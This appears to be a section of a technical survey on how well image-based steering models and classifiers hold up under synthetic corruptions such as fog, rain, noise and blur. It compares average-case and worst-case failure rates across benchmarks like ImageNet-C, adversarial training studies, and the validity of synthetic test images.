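### Training on the worst corruptions

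The obvious remedy for failures found by a search is to train on the conditions that cause them. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) did this with nine kinds of image damage: blur, noise, lens distortion and shifts in six color channels, including brightness. They altered copies of the training data at several strength levels. In each round of training, they picked the level of each kind that currently gave the lowest accuracy and trained on those nine copies together with the clean images.

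This is training against the worst setting for each kind of damage, since all images in a copy have the same level. The natural comparison is with plain augmentation, which trains on all the levels. Shen and colleagues report errors relative to a model that trained only on clean images:

| Training | One kind of damage | Several kinds at once | Kinds absent from training, such as fog and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
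| All levels | 51% | 76% | 82% |
| Worst level of each kind | 49% | 64% | 76% |
| Worst level, with an extra network branch for blur and noise | 37% | 54% | 62% |

Choosing the worst level of damage hardly helps against a single kind, but it helps more against several kinds combined. The largest gains over plain augmentation come with the extra branch, which changes the network rather than the choice of images.

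Training on random levels of damage can also work better than training on the worst ones. In *AutoJoin*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) damaged each training image at a random level and raised the maximum level as the model improved. During training, a second network also learned to reconstruct the clean image, which pushed the model to ignore the damage. They compared the result with the method of Shen and colleagues and with MaxUp, which makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the worst one. The next table shows mean accuracy on the SullyChen driving dataset. Mean accuracy is the share of images with an error below a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 1.5 to 75 degrees.

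| Training | Images it trains on | Clean | One kind of damage | Several kinds at once | Unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean only | 86.2% | 66.2% | 38.5% | 67.4% |
| MaxUp | Worst of several copies per image | 79.2% | 77.4% | 61.7% | 73.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | Worst level for the whole dataset | 87.4% | 84.7% | 53.7% | 78.5% |
| AutoJoin | Random strength per image | 89.5% | 86.9% | 64.7% | 81.9% |

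AutoJoin was also ahead in every column on Audi's dataset A2D2. Villarreal and colleagues have shown that a method without search can beat two methods that look for the worst case. AutoJoin's advantage may come from the reconstruction task and not from the random strengths, so they have not shown that random training is better in itself.

But all these tests average over many kinds and levels of damage, so they estimate average-case performance even for models trained on the worst case. To see whether that training protects against the worst level, a tester would have to run a new search on each trained model.

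Volpi and Murino ran such a search on their own models, which were not steering models. On street scenes, evolutionary search cut the ordinary model's accuracy to 31.1%. The worst accuracy a new search could find was 81.1% after training on random combinations of image transformations and 82.2% after training on combinations from evolutionary search, so random training gave almost all of the protection. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the worst accuracy was 86.2% after random training and 91.3% after training with evolutionary search.

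## Does robustness to common corruptions imply worst-case robustness?

A steering model that copes with ordinary fog, blur and noise may not cope with the worst cases. The evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, where the link between the two kinds of robustness depends on the type of corruption. Classifiers that resist the worst small pixel changes usually also do better on images with random noise, but they often do worse on foggy or low-contrast ones.

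### How ImageNet-C scores a classifier

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied their 75 corruptions to ImageNet photographs and called the result ImageNet-C. The 15 types of damage fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression.

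Some corruption types are much harder than others. To make them comparable, the benchmark adds up a classifier's error rates at the five strengths of each type and expresses the total as a percentage of the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these percentages over the 15 types.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error rate | Score of ResNet-50 | Error rate of ResNet-50 |
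|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 74% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% |

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also gives more weight to the corruption types on which AlexNet made fewer errors. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point lowers the score by 1.8 points for brightness but only by 1.1 points for Gaussian noise.

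Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7, but the error rate on unaltered photographs also fell, from 43.5% to 23.9%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only how much accuracy each network lost to the corruptions, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. They concluded that robustness itself had barely changed. Larger networks did better. For example, ResNeXt-101 had a mean corruption error of 62.2 and scored 80 for the accuracy lost.

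New training methods have since brought similar gains without a larger network. The ResNet-50 figures in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) imply a mean corruption error of about 61 with a method called DeepAugment, compared with 77 for ordinary training.

The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, and the compression affects the results. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network on the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory but 10% on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference.

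### A failure rate without labels

The companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses the frame sequences described earlier to measure how often the predicted label flips. This flip probability is a metamorphic violation rate with a tolerance of zero, and computing it requires no correct labels. AlexNet's flip probability was 4.9% for brightness, 7.1% for tilt and 11.9% for snow. ResNet-50 flipped about 40% less often in each case. ResNet-18, a smaller network, flipped in 15.6% of comparisons between neighboring frames when the picture slowly grew or shrank.

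Both benchmarks estimate average-case behavior, but they can rank the same classifiers differently, because a classifier that gives the same wrong answer on every frame never flips. ResNet-18 had a lower mean corruption error than the older VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9) but a higher flip rate (72.8 against 66.9), with both measures scaled so that AlexNet is at 100.

### Equal weights instead of real frequencies

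ImageNet-C gives equal weight to its 15 corruption types, as it does to the five strengths. Noise and blur make up seven of the types, while fog is only one. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that occur often in natural images, but the equal weights are not based on measured frequencies.

The corruption types also overlap. Laugros and colleagues trained one network on images with corruption A, another on images with corruption B, and a third on clean images. Two corruptions overlap if training on each helps against the other. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped with one another. A method that helps against one of them therefore gets credit for the same improvement several times.

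Four training methods that do well on ImageNet-C lowered ResNet-50's score by 10 to 22 points on the eight corruption types that overlap most. On the other seven, which include fog, brightness and contrast, they lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

Laugros and colleagues also found two corruptions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One adds a plain border around the picture, and the other covers a square of it. Three of the four methods made ResNet-50 worse on both. With DeepAugment, for example, the score for the covered square (higher is worse) rose from 63 to 72. Doing well on average on one list of corruptions therefore doesn't guarantee doing well on average on another, let alone in the worst case.

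### Why a random change must be larger than the worst one

Noise changes every pixel independently, which makes the gap between random and worst-case changes very large. We can treat a 224 × 224 color image as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each number in the image. A linear classifier separates two labels in this space with a flat boundary.

If an image lies at distance r from the boundary, the worst change moves it straight toward the boundary and needs length r to reach it. A change at an angle θ to that direction needs length r / |cos θ|. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, so a random change must be about √d times as long as the worst one. For the 224 × 224 image, √d is about 388.

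*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to neural networks whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. They also showed that the smallest label-changing perturbation within the span of m random directions is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. When m is 1% of d, this factor is 10, compared with 388 for a single random direction.

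The same argument applies to a steering model that is linear in its pixels, with the steering-angle tolerance replacing the decision boundary. A 100 × 100 color image, the size the Dave models use, has 30,000 values, so random noise would have to be about 173 times as large as the worst-case pixel perturbation to change the angle by the same amount.

None of this applies to a rotation. A rotation has one parameter, so the rotated versions of an image form a curve through the space of images, and a tester can only move along it in either direction. Adding a shift gives three parameters, and if the model's decision boundary were flat in those parameters, the formula with d = 3 would give a factor of 1.7. The √(d/m) version doesn't help either, because it assumes random directions, and a rotation moves all the edges in an image together.

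A flat boundary can't explain the large gap that Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts, because the failures were scattered over a wide range of settings.

### What errors in noise reveal

For noise, the geometry allows a prediction. Ford and colleagues start from a linear classifier and an image to which they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, the nearest error lies at distance

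−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of μ = 1%, it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then used gradient steps to search for the nearest misclassified input. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. They conclude that it is unsurprising that tiny changes can fool these classifiers, given how often they fail in noise.

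They also cite a theorem that holds for any classifier, linear or not. If the classifier fails on a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. So a classifier that fails in noise at all must have worst-case failures close to many of the noisy copies.

A low error rate in noise guarantees only limited worst-case robustness. Suppose better training cuts the error rate at σ = 0.1 by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million. By the linear formula, the distance to the nearest error only about doubles, from 0.23 to 0.48. Measuring an error rate that low would also take millions of noisy copies per image.

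A model can also be robust to worst-case changes but not to common corruptions. One classifier for handwritten digits had learned to resist small pixel changes, probably by pushing every pixel toward black or white. It was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier, and 27.5% accurate in noise that blackens random pixels, compared with 81.4%.

Testing in noise still has a practical use. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses against adversarial attacks. These defenses later turned out only to make gradient search fail, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This quick test would have raised doubts about them from the start.

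### Does training on the worst pixel changes help?

If the two kinds of robustness go together, adversarial training on tiny pixel changes should also improve accuracy on ordinary corruptions. Ford and colleagues compared three versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one that had trained on images with random Gaussian noise. The figures are accuracies averaged over five strengths:

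| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
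| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The overall gain of about five points combines large gains and large losses. Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on noise and glass blur, hardly changed it on motion blur, and lowered it by 18 points in fog and 15 at low contrast. In the strongest fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%.

One likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixels, such as the ones noise adds. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences that outline objects, so the network may miss the objects.

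Training for greater worst-case robustness can also erase gains in robustness to common corruptions. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on worst-case changes of different sizes. Accuracy on corrupted images was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% when each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255.

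Ford and colleagues had still found a gain with a network trained in the usual way. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference in the numbers to a different network and different training settings. On ImageNet, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that this type of adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, again most of all in fog and at low contrast. Kireev and colleagues explain such results by the large changes used in training those networks, but even their best sizes gained little on 100 ImageNet categories:

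| Training | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, limit on each pixel | 82.7% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, limit on the total change | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| Random noise on half of the images | 85.0% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 52.3% |
| AugMix with a penalty for inconsistent answers | 88.6% | 59.3% |

AugMix mixes several randomly chosen alterations of each training image, without any search. It beat both kinds of adversarial training on both datasets, and adding a penalty for inconsistent answers improved the results further. The row for random noise overstates the benefit of training on noise, because the test also contains noise. Even in these experiments, both adversarial training and training on noise made performance on fog and contrast worse.

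A method can also improve average-case robustness without protecting against attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defense that attackers had already broken, still made a classifier's predictions flip about 41% less often on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

### A change to the network that separates the two

The experiments above change the training images. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) instead changes how the network stores information. Some units in a classifier respond mainly to one category, and others respond to many. A unit's class selectivity is the difference between its average response to the category it responds to most and its average response to the rest, divided by the sum of the two averages. A hypothetical unit with an average response of 0.6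 to dogs and 0.2 to everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity. Penalizing it raised accuracy on a small version of ImageNet-C from 13.5% to 17.0%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. But it also made the same networks more vulnerable to worst-case pixel changes.

To explain this, they measured the number of independent directions in which the activity of the network's early layers varies. Worst-case changes increased this number more than ordinary corruptions did, and it was higher in networks with low selectivity. They argue that more units in such networks respond consistently to a change, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

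This is evidence that the two kinds of robustness can move in opposite directions within one network design. It doesn't prove that they must, since adversarial training improved both for noise. The gain of 3.5 points is also small, and the improved network still gets only 17% of corrupted images right.

### The worst fog and the worst snow

So far the worst case has meant a tiny change to the pixels, while the average case has meant visible damage such as fog. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of damage for both. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built adversarial versions of fog and snow. They draw fog with the same method as ImageNet-C, but instead of using a random pattern, they adjust it over 200 gradient steps to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. For snow, they adjust the brightness and direction of the flakes.

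Random fog and snow of this kind barely affected the classifiers, but optimized versions caused confident errors. The optimization made the snowflakes fainter, and light snow in the right places did more damage than heavy random snow. A tester who only made the snow thicker would miss these more damaging cases.

The score for each attack compares a classifier's accuracy at six strengths with the accuracy of a network trained against that same attack, which scores about 100:

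| Classifier | Worst fog | Worst snow | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 28.6 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| Larger network, trained on about a billion images | 26.2 | 20.3 | 19.0 |

AugMix roughly doubled the scores although it never searches for bad cases. Adversarial training on pixel changes raised the average over the six attacks much further, from 14.0 to 50.7 in a separate experiment with 100 categories. But it did not substantially improve the score for fog, one of the six, whereas the random variety in AugMix's training did help against worst-case fog.

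In 2023, a larger team published a new version of the paper under the same title, with 19 attacks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues compared the results with ImageNet-C and found a clear split. Classifiers that do well on ImageNet-C also tend to do well against the random versions of the attacks. Against the optimized versions, the pattern across classifiers looks more like the one for worst-case pixel changes. The figures below are accuracies for five of their classifiers:

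| Classifier | Unaltered | Worst small pixel changes | Worst snow | Worst warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 (huge) | 86.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 42.5% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.2% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarial training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 30.2% | 23.8% |

The classifiers rank in the same order under snow as under pixel changes, and in nearly the same order when all ten from the main comparison are included. Their order is very different under warping, which stretches and bends the picture. ConvNeXt-V2 never withstood the pixel changes but was almost the best under warping.

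AugMix and DeepAugment each do well on ImageNet-C, but combining them raised ResNet-50's average accuracy over eight optimized attacks only from 1.0% to 1.8%. This looks much worse than the doubling that Kang and colleagues found for AugMix. Scoring probably explains part of the difference, since their score includes weak attacks and the later one uses a single medium strength.

### Where the two rankings agree

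The three CIFAR-10 classifiers of Ford and colleagues rank differently under worst-case pixel changes than under some common corruptions. Under small worst-case pixel changes, the adversarially trained classifier did best, the one trained on noise came second, and the ordinary one came last. The order is the same in glass blur. In noise, the first two swap places, and in defocus blur, fog and contrast, the ordinary classifier comes first. Adversarial training on pixels also did little for CIFAR-10 classifiers under the worst rotations and shifts.

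Rankings under random and worst-case conditions can differ even for one kind of weather, such as snow. Adversarial training left accuracy in random snow almost unchanged on CIFAR-10, but it raised ResNet-50's accuracy in worst-case snow on ImageNet from 0.1% to 15.6%. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it fits the difference that Kaufmann and colleagues found between random and optimized attacks.

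All these rankings are for classifiers from 2023 or earlier, not steering models. Still, fog, contrast and rotation are among the families in which the rankings disagree most, and they are standard in tests of steering models. A steering model's resistance to tiny pixel changes is therefore a poor guide to its violation rate in fog.

The gap between the average-case and worst-case failure rates for fog probably depends on what the tester varies. If the tester varies only the density, the thickest fog may come close to the worst case. If the pattern of the fog can vary too, there are many more parameters to search, and a few random patterns will probably miss the worst ones.

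## Do failures on synthetic rain and fog show what happens in real weather?

A steering model that breaks the metamorphic relation on an artificially foggy image would not necessarily make the same mistake in real fog. Adding the fog may have changed the correct steering angle, the image may look unlike anything a car's camera records, or the fog may be so thick that a human driver would be unable to see the road too. These problems affect a search for the worst case more than they affect an average-case failure rate.

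### When the right answer changes

Tian and colleagues conceded that no simple rule gives the correct angle after a 30-degree rotation. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco were stricter in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 types of image change from the literature and excluded rotation, shear and reflection, because even a person may be unable to give a valid driving command for the altered image. They also excluded changes made by image generators.

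They argue that DeepTest's sideways shifts don't match realistic driving either, but they kept shifts and scaling in their own driving tests. So even researchers trying to remove invalid changes don't apply one consistent rule.

Fog and rain don't change the shape of the road, so the steering relation is safer to assume for them than for rotation. It is less clear whether the relation holds for snow, which can cover the lane lines. A driver may then follow the tracks of earlier cars instead of the middle of the lane.

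### When no camera would take the picture

DeepRoad criticizes the synthetic weather in DeepTest. DeepTest draws rain as lines over a sunny picture, but real rain usually wets the windshield or the lens and blurs the view. Its fog looks like a dimmed picture mixed with smoke, while the density of real fog varies with depth. This could matter a lot for steering, because a driver in real fog can often still see the nearest lane markings, while an even haze weakens near and far markings alike.

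In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues also objected that a car's camera would rarely capture a tilted or slanted scene. They argue that a tester can't tell from such images whether a wrong steering angle comes from a flaw in the model or in the test. Tian and colleagues partly agree, writing that their images may not be exactly reproducible in reality because the position of the sun and the size and angle of the raindrops are unpredictable.

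DeepRoad's image generator avoids the drawn lines, but Zhang and colleagues can't control what it changes, and trees or cars may disappear from the picture. They know of no good standard for measuring realism, so they print examples and let readers judge. All of the hard rain came from one 69-minute video, and they removed the frames in which wipers crossed the windshield because these would have made the generated images worse. The generated rain therefore lacks the wipers that a camera behind a windshield records whenever it rains hard.

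A generator can also cause violations unrelated to weather. In the control by Li and colleagues, redrawing sunny images as sunny caused almost as many violations as random rain. Few tests of steering models include such a control, although it only requires redrawing each image in the weather it already shows.

### Screening out unsuitable images

DeepRoad has a second part that decides whether an image is a valid input for the steering model. It works in four steps:

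1. VGGNet, a network trained to classify photographs, turns each image into a long list of numbers that describe its content and texture.
2. A standard compression method reduces each list to three numbers, so that every image becomes a point in space.
3. The program measures how far a new image lies from its 100 nearest neighbors among 600 training images and averages those distances.
4. It rejects the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

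With a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected 100% of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The rainy and snowy images were real frames from YouTube, and the check rejected them because they differ from the sunny images in the training data. It therefore measures how familiar an image is, not how realistic. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the car to hand control back to the driver in conditions it has not learned. They did not run the check on their own generated images.

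The YouTube videos show other roads through other cameras, so some of the distance may not come from the weather. Testing realism would require measuring the distance between generated and real rain, ideally in images from the same camera.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared automatic checks of this kind with human judgment. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. An unrealistic image, such as an obviously edited photo of a dog, can still be valid.

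One of the two checks tested, SelfOracle, was built for self-driving cars. It trains a network to compress and rebuild the training images, then rejects any new image that the network rebuilds badly. Across both checks, the verdicts matched those of people 78% of the time. Some mismatches were images that people accepted and a check rejected, and others were the reverse. For one set of altered house-number images, SelfOracle accepted 1%, while people could read a digit in 61%. It also accepted all 20 generated pictures of pizza in another set. The two human judges agreed on ten of those and rejected four of the ten.

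### When a person couldn't see it either

A tester can instead limit each change to what people can handle. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) did this for recognizing cars in photographs. About 2,000 participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. Each picture was altered in one of eight ways, including brightness, contrast, frost and blur, and was judged by five people.

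To compare different changes on one scale, Hu and colleagues used a score for visible change. It is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the visual information in the original disappears. The limit for each type of change is the score at which people start to do significantly worse. They measured two such limits:

- One marks the point at which people's accuracy falls below their accuracy on the original pictures.
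- The other marks the point at which people start to change the answers they gave for the originals.

Accuracy and consistency can start to drop at very different scores. When image contrast was changed, people's accuracy held up to a score of 0.77, but their answers became less consistent at 0.28. A metamorphic test checks consistency, so it would have to stop at a much lower score.

ImageNet-C, the benchmark of common corruptions, does not match the limits of what people can tolerate. Its brightness changes exceed those limits, while its noise, blur and frost stop short of them.

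None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met their requirements with 95% confidence. The requirements are strict, however, because they allow no loss of accuracy within the human limit. An ordinary ResNet-50 failed when its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.1% in frost. The loss was more serious on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where one network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

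These limits don't apply directly to steering. The eight changes don't include fog, rain or snow, and recognizing a car is a different task from following a lane. A driver also sees a moving scene for much longer than a fifth of a second. A similar experiment for steering could show drivers altered road images, ask for a steering angle, and exclude any setting at which their answers get worse.

Lambertenghi and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea. They increased each change until they could no longer understand the scene, and took the strength just below that point as the maximum. This is quick, but it relies on the judgment of a few researchers, and by design the scene is barely understandable in the strongest images.

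### How many violations are false alarms?

The 130 false alarms that Tian and colleagues found by hand make up 2.1% of their violations, but the share differs between the types of test:

| Source of the violations | Violations | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple transformations | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| Search for combined transformations | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |

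Rambo accounts for 90 of the 130. All the researchers reviewed the images and agreed on the verdicts, but they describe the inspection as subjective and approximate. Nobody outside the team took part.

They also checked only whether the model's output was safe. If the fog hides the road completely and the model swerves, the unsafe output counts as a genuine violation, even though no driver could have done better. Unrealistic fog would pass the inspection in the same way. The 2.1% is therefore a lower limit on the share of misleading violations, and the very low figure for fog is the least trustworthy.

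Other studies found much higher shares of invalid tests. In AutoMT, Liang and colleagues used image editors to make the changes, and only 40.7% of the resulting tests on German roads and 47.9% on Californian ones were valid. The main cause was that only about half of the edits passed the check that the intended change appeared in the picture. Writing the relations by hand didn't solve the problem, as 50.4% of those tests were valid in Germany and 38.8% in California.

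A missing edit can distort the result in either direction. If the rule requires the car to slow down for a pedestrian and the editor fails to add one, the test records a violation when the model correctly drives on. If the rule requires the car's behavior to stay the same, the model passes without having faced any new condition.

Liang and colleagues then showed 118 valid pairs of scenes to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the model's reaction was reasonable:

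| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Test reported no violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

Drivers judged one in three of the reported violations (14.8 out of 44.1) to be false alarms. The test and the drivers agreed on 66.2% of the cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance given how often each found a violation. The drivers agreed only weakly with one another, so their judgment isn't a firm standard. In one disputed case, the test required the car to slow down in snow, but drivers thought the unchanged speed was fine. These relations concern speed as well as steering, so the one-in-three figure may not hold for a test that only adds fog and checks the steering angle.

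Riccio and Tonella studied five programs that search for images a classifier gets wrong. For house numbers, each program started from pictures of a 5 and altered them until the classifier gave another answer. People then read the altered pictures:

| Program | People could read a digit | Of those, still a 5 | Genuine errors, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
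| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Sinvad produced readable house numbers nine times out of ten, but it had usually turned the 5 into another digit, so the classifier's "wrong" answer may well have been right. For large photographs of pizza, at least 83% of the valid images still showed pizza. The percentages are rough because the experiment used only one label per dataset and 20 to 100 images per program. The study used 220 human judges, two for each image.

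### Why a worst-case search collects invalid images

Suppose a tester applies 50 densities of fog to each of 100 road images, and the road stays visible at all but the thickest. The model fails on all 100 images at the thickest density, and on half of them it also fails at ten of the other densities.

| | With the unreadable density | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case rate | 12% (600 of 5,000 tests) | 10.2% (500 of 4,900) |
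| Per-image worst-case rate | 100% | 50% |

As in the earlier example with four images, one extreme setting changes the worst-case rate far more than the average. It also changes which failures the tester sees. In the average-case test, one violation in six comes from an unreadable picture. A search that keeps the largest change in steering angle for each image may return only unreadable pictures, since a model's output can change most when the road is no longer visible.

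Riccio and Tonella tested programs that all searched for errors, and on average only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their original label. The study had no comparison group of randomly altered images, so it doesn't show how much the searching contributed to the label changes.

The tester can reduce the problem by setting limits before the search starts, for example by allowing only densities at which drivers still steer correctly. Checking the images afterwards is less useful, because the search may have produced only images that the tester has to discard.

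Even when a search returns only valid images, the failure rate depends on the model it targeted. ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested many other classifiers on it. Those with lower general accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing. Above that level, each additional point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Photographs that were hard for ResNet-50 and similar networks were thus much easier for better ones, and the worst fog found for Rambo may likewise be harmless for another steering model.

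### Do scores on altered photographs predict accuracy on new ones?

Taori and colleagues also provide the largest comparison between synthetic and natural changes, testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered the photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather or adversarial attacks. Others used new, unaltered photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

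A comparison of raw accuracies would be misleading, because a better classifier usually does better on everything. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the score on the original images

The expected accuracy comes from 78 classifiers with ordinary training. For these classifiers, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A classifier with positive effective robustness does better on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy on the original test set.

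They then checked whether effective robustness to synthetic changes correlates with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in the remaining classifiers. There were more than 100 of these, and most had special training for robustness or much more training data. The correlation was practically zero (−0.05) for adversarial attacks and 0.24 for the average over common corruptions, which means that one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

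Neither number shows whether synthetic fog predicts accuracy in real fog, because ImageNetV2 doesn't differ from ImageNet in weather. A classifier's score on synthetic fog might predict its accuracy in real fog quite well but be a poor predictor of its accuracy on a new collection of ordinary photographs. Averaging over many corruptions can also hide individual ones that predict better. Brightness and blur correlated better than most with the results on new datasets, but no single synthetic change was a consistent predictor. Training on brightness changes or blur did not make classifiers much more robust to new datasets.

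*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also addresses the weak correlation between robustness to synthetic corruptions and robustness to natural changes. It proposes a method for choosing a set of corruptions, and the selected sets predict robustness to natural changes better than existing benchmarks do. This suggests that the correlation is weak partly because of which corruptions the benchmarks include.

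Worst-case robustness carried over to one kind of real data. Taori and colleagues used sets of neighboring video frames that look nearly the same to people, and scored each classifier on its worst frame within ten frames of a chosen one. This is close to a per-image worst-case rate, but with real changes instead of synthetic ones. Classifiers trained against adversarial pixel changes had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Their worst-frame accuracy was still lower than that of the same type of network with ordinary training, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average, because adversarial training had lowered their accuracy overall.

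A steering test could use real footage in the same way and measure how far the angle jumps between neighboring frames. At Udacity's 20 frames per second, ten frames span half a second, and the correct angle can change in that time on a bend, so the tester would have to compare the jumps with the driver's steering.

### Two kinds of synthetic fog

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested SegFormer on two versions of fog. SegFormer labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, tree and so on, but doesn't steer. The scenes come from Virtual KITTI, a copy of real drives that a game engine renders in several kinds of weather. For one version of fog, the researchers applied an image filter to the clear scenes. For the other, they used the scenes the engine had rendered with fog. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by the total area the two cover,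 so 1 is perfect.

| Version of the scene | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.66 |
| Fog filter, average over five strengths | 0.56 |
| Fog filter, most damaging strength | 0.29 |
| Rendered fog | 0.37 |
| Rendered rain | 0.39 |
| Brightness filter, average over five strengths | 0.66 |
| Rendered morning, overcast sky or sunset | 0.67 to 0.69 |

Changes in light hardly affect the network under either method. For fog, the average loss across the filter's strengths is 0.10, while rendered fog causes a loss of 0.30. The filter's most damaging strength overstates the loss. The rendered fog may be denser than the filter's fog is on average, so the gap doesn't prove that the filter draws fog badly. But an average over five arbitrary strengths can be wrong by a factor of three for a particular fog.

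When steering models drove in a simulator, the snow filter caused more failures than the fog filter, but fog caused more failures than snow when the simulator produced the weather. The trained models and the roads also differed between these two tests, so how the weather was produced may not be the only reason for the reversal.

Training on filtered images seemed to help with rendered weather. After one round of extra training, SegFormer's score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in rendered fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rendered rain, although the filters don't include rain. But the filtered images came from a drive that wasn't in the network's original training data, and its score on clear scenes rose too, from 0.66 to 0.72. The gain may come partly from the new scenes, and the experiment didn't test training on the same scenes without filters.

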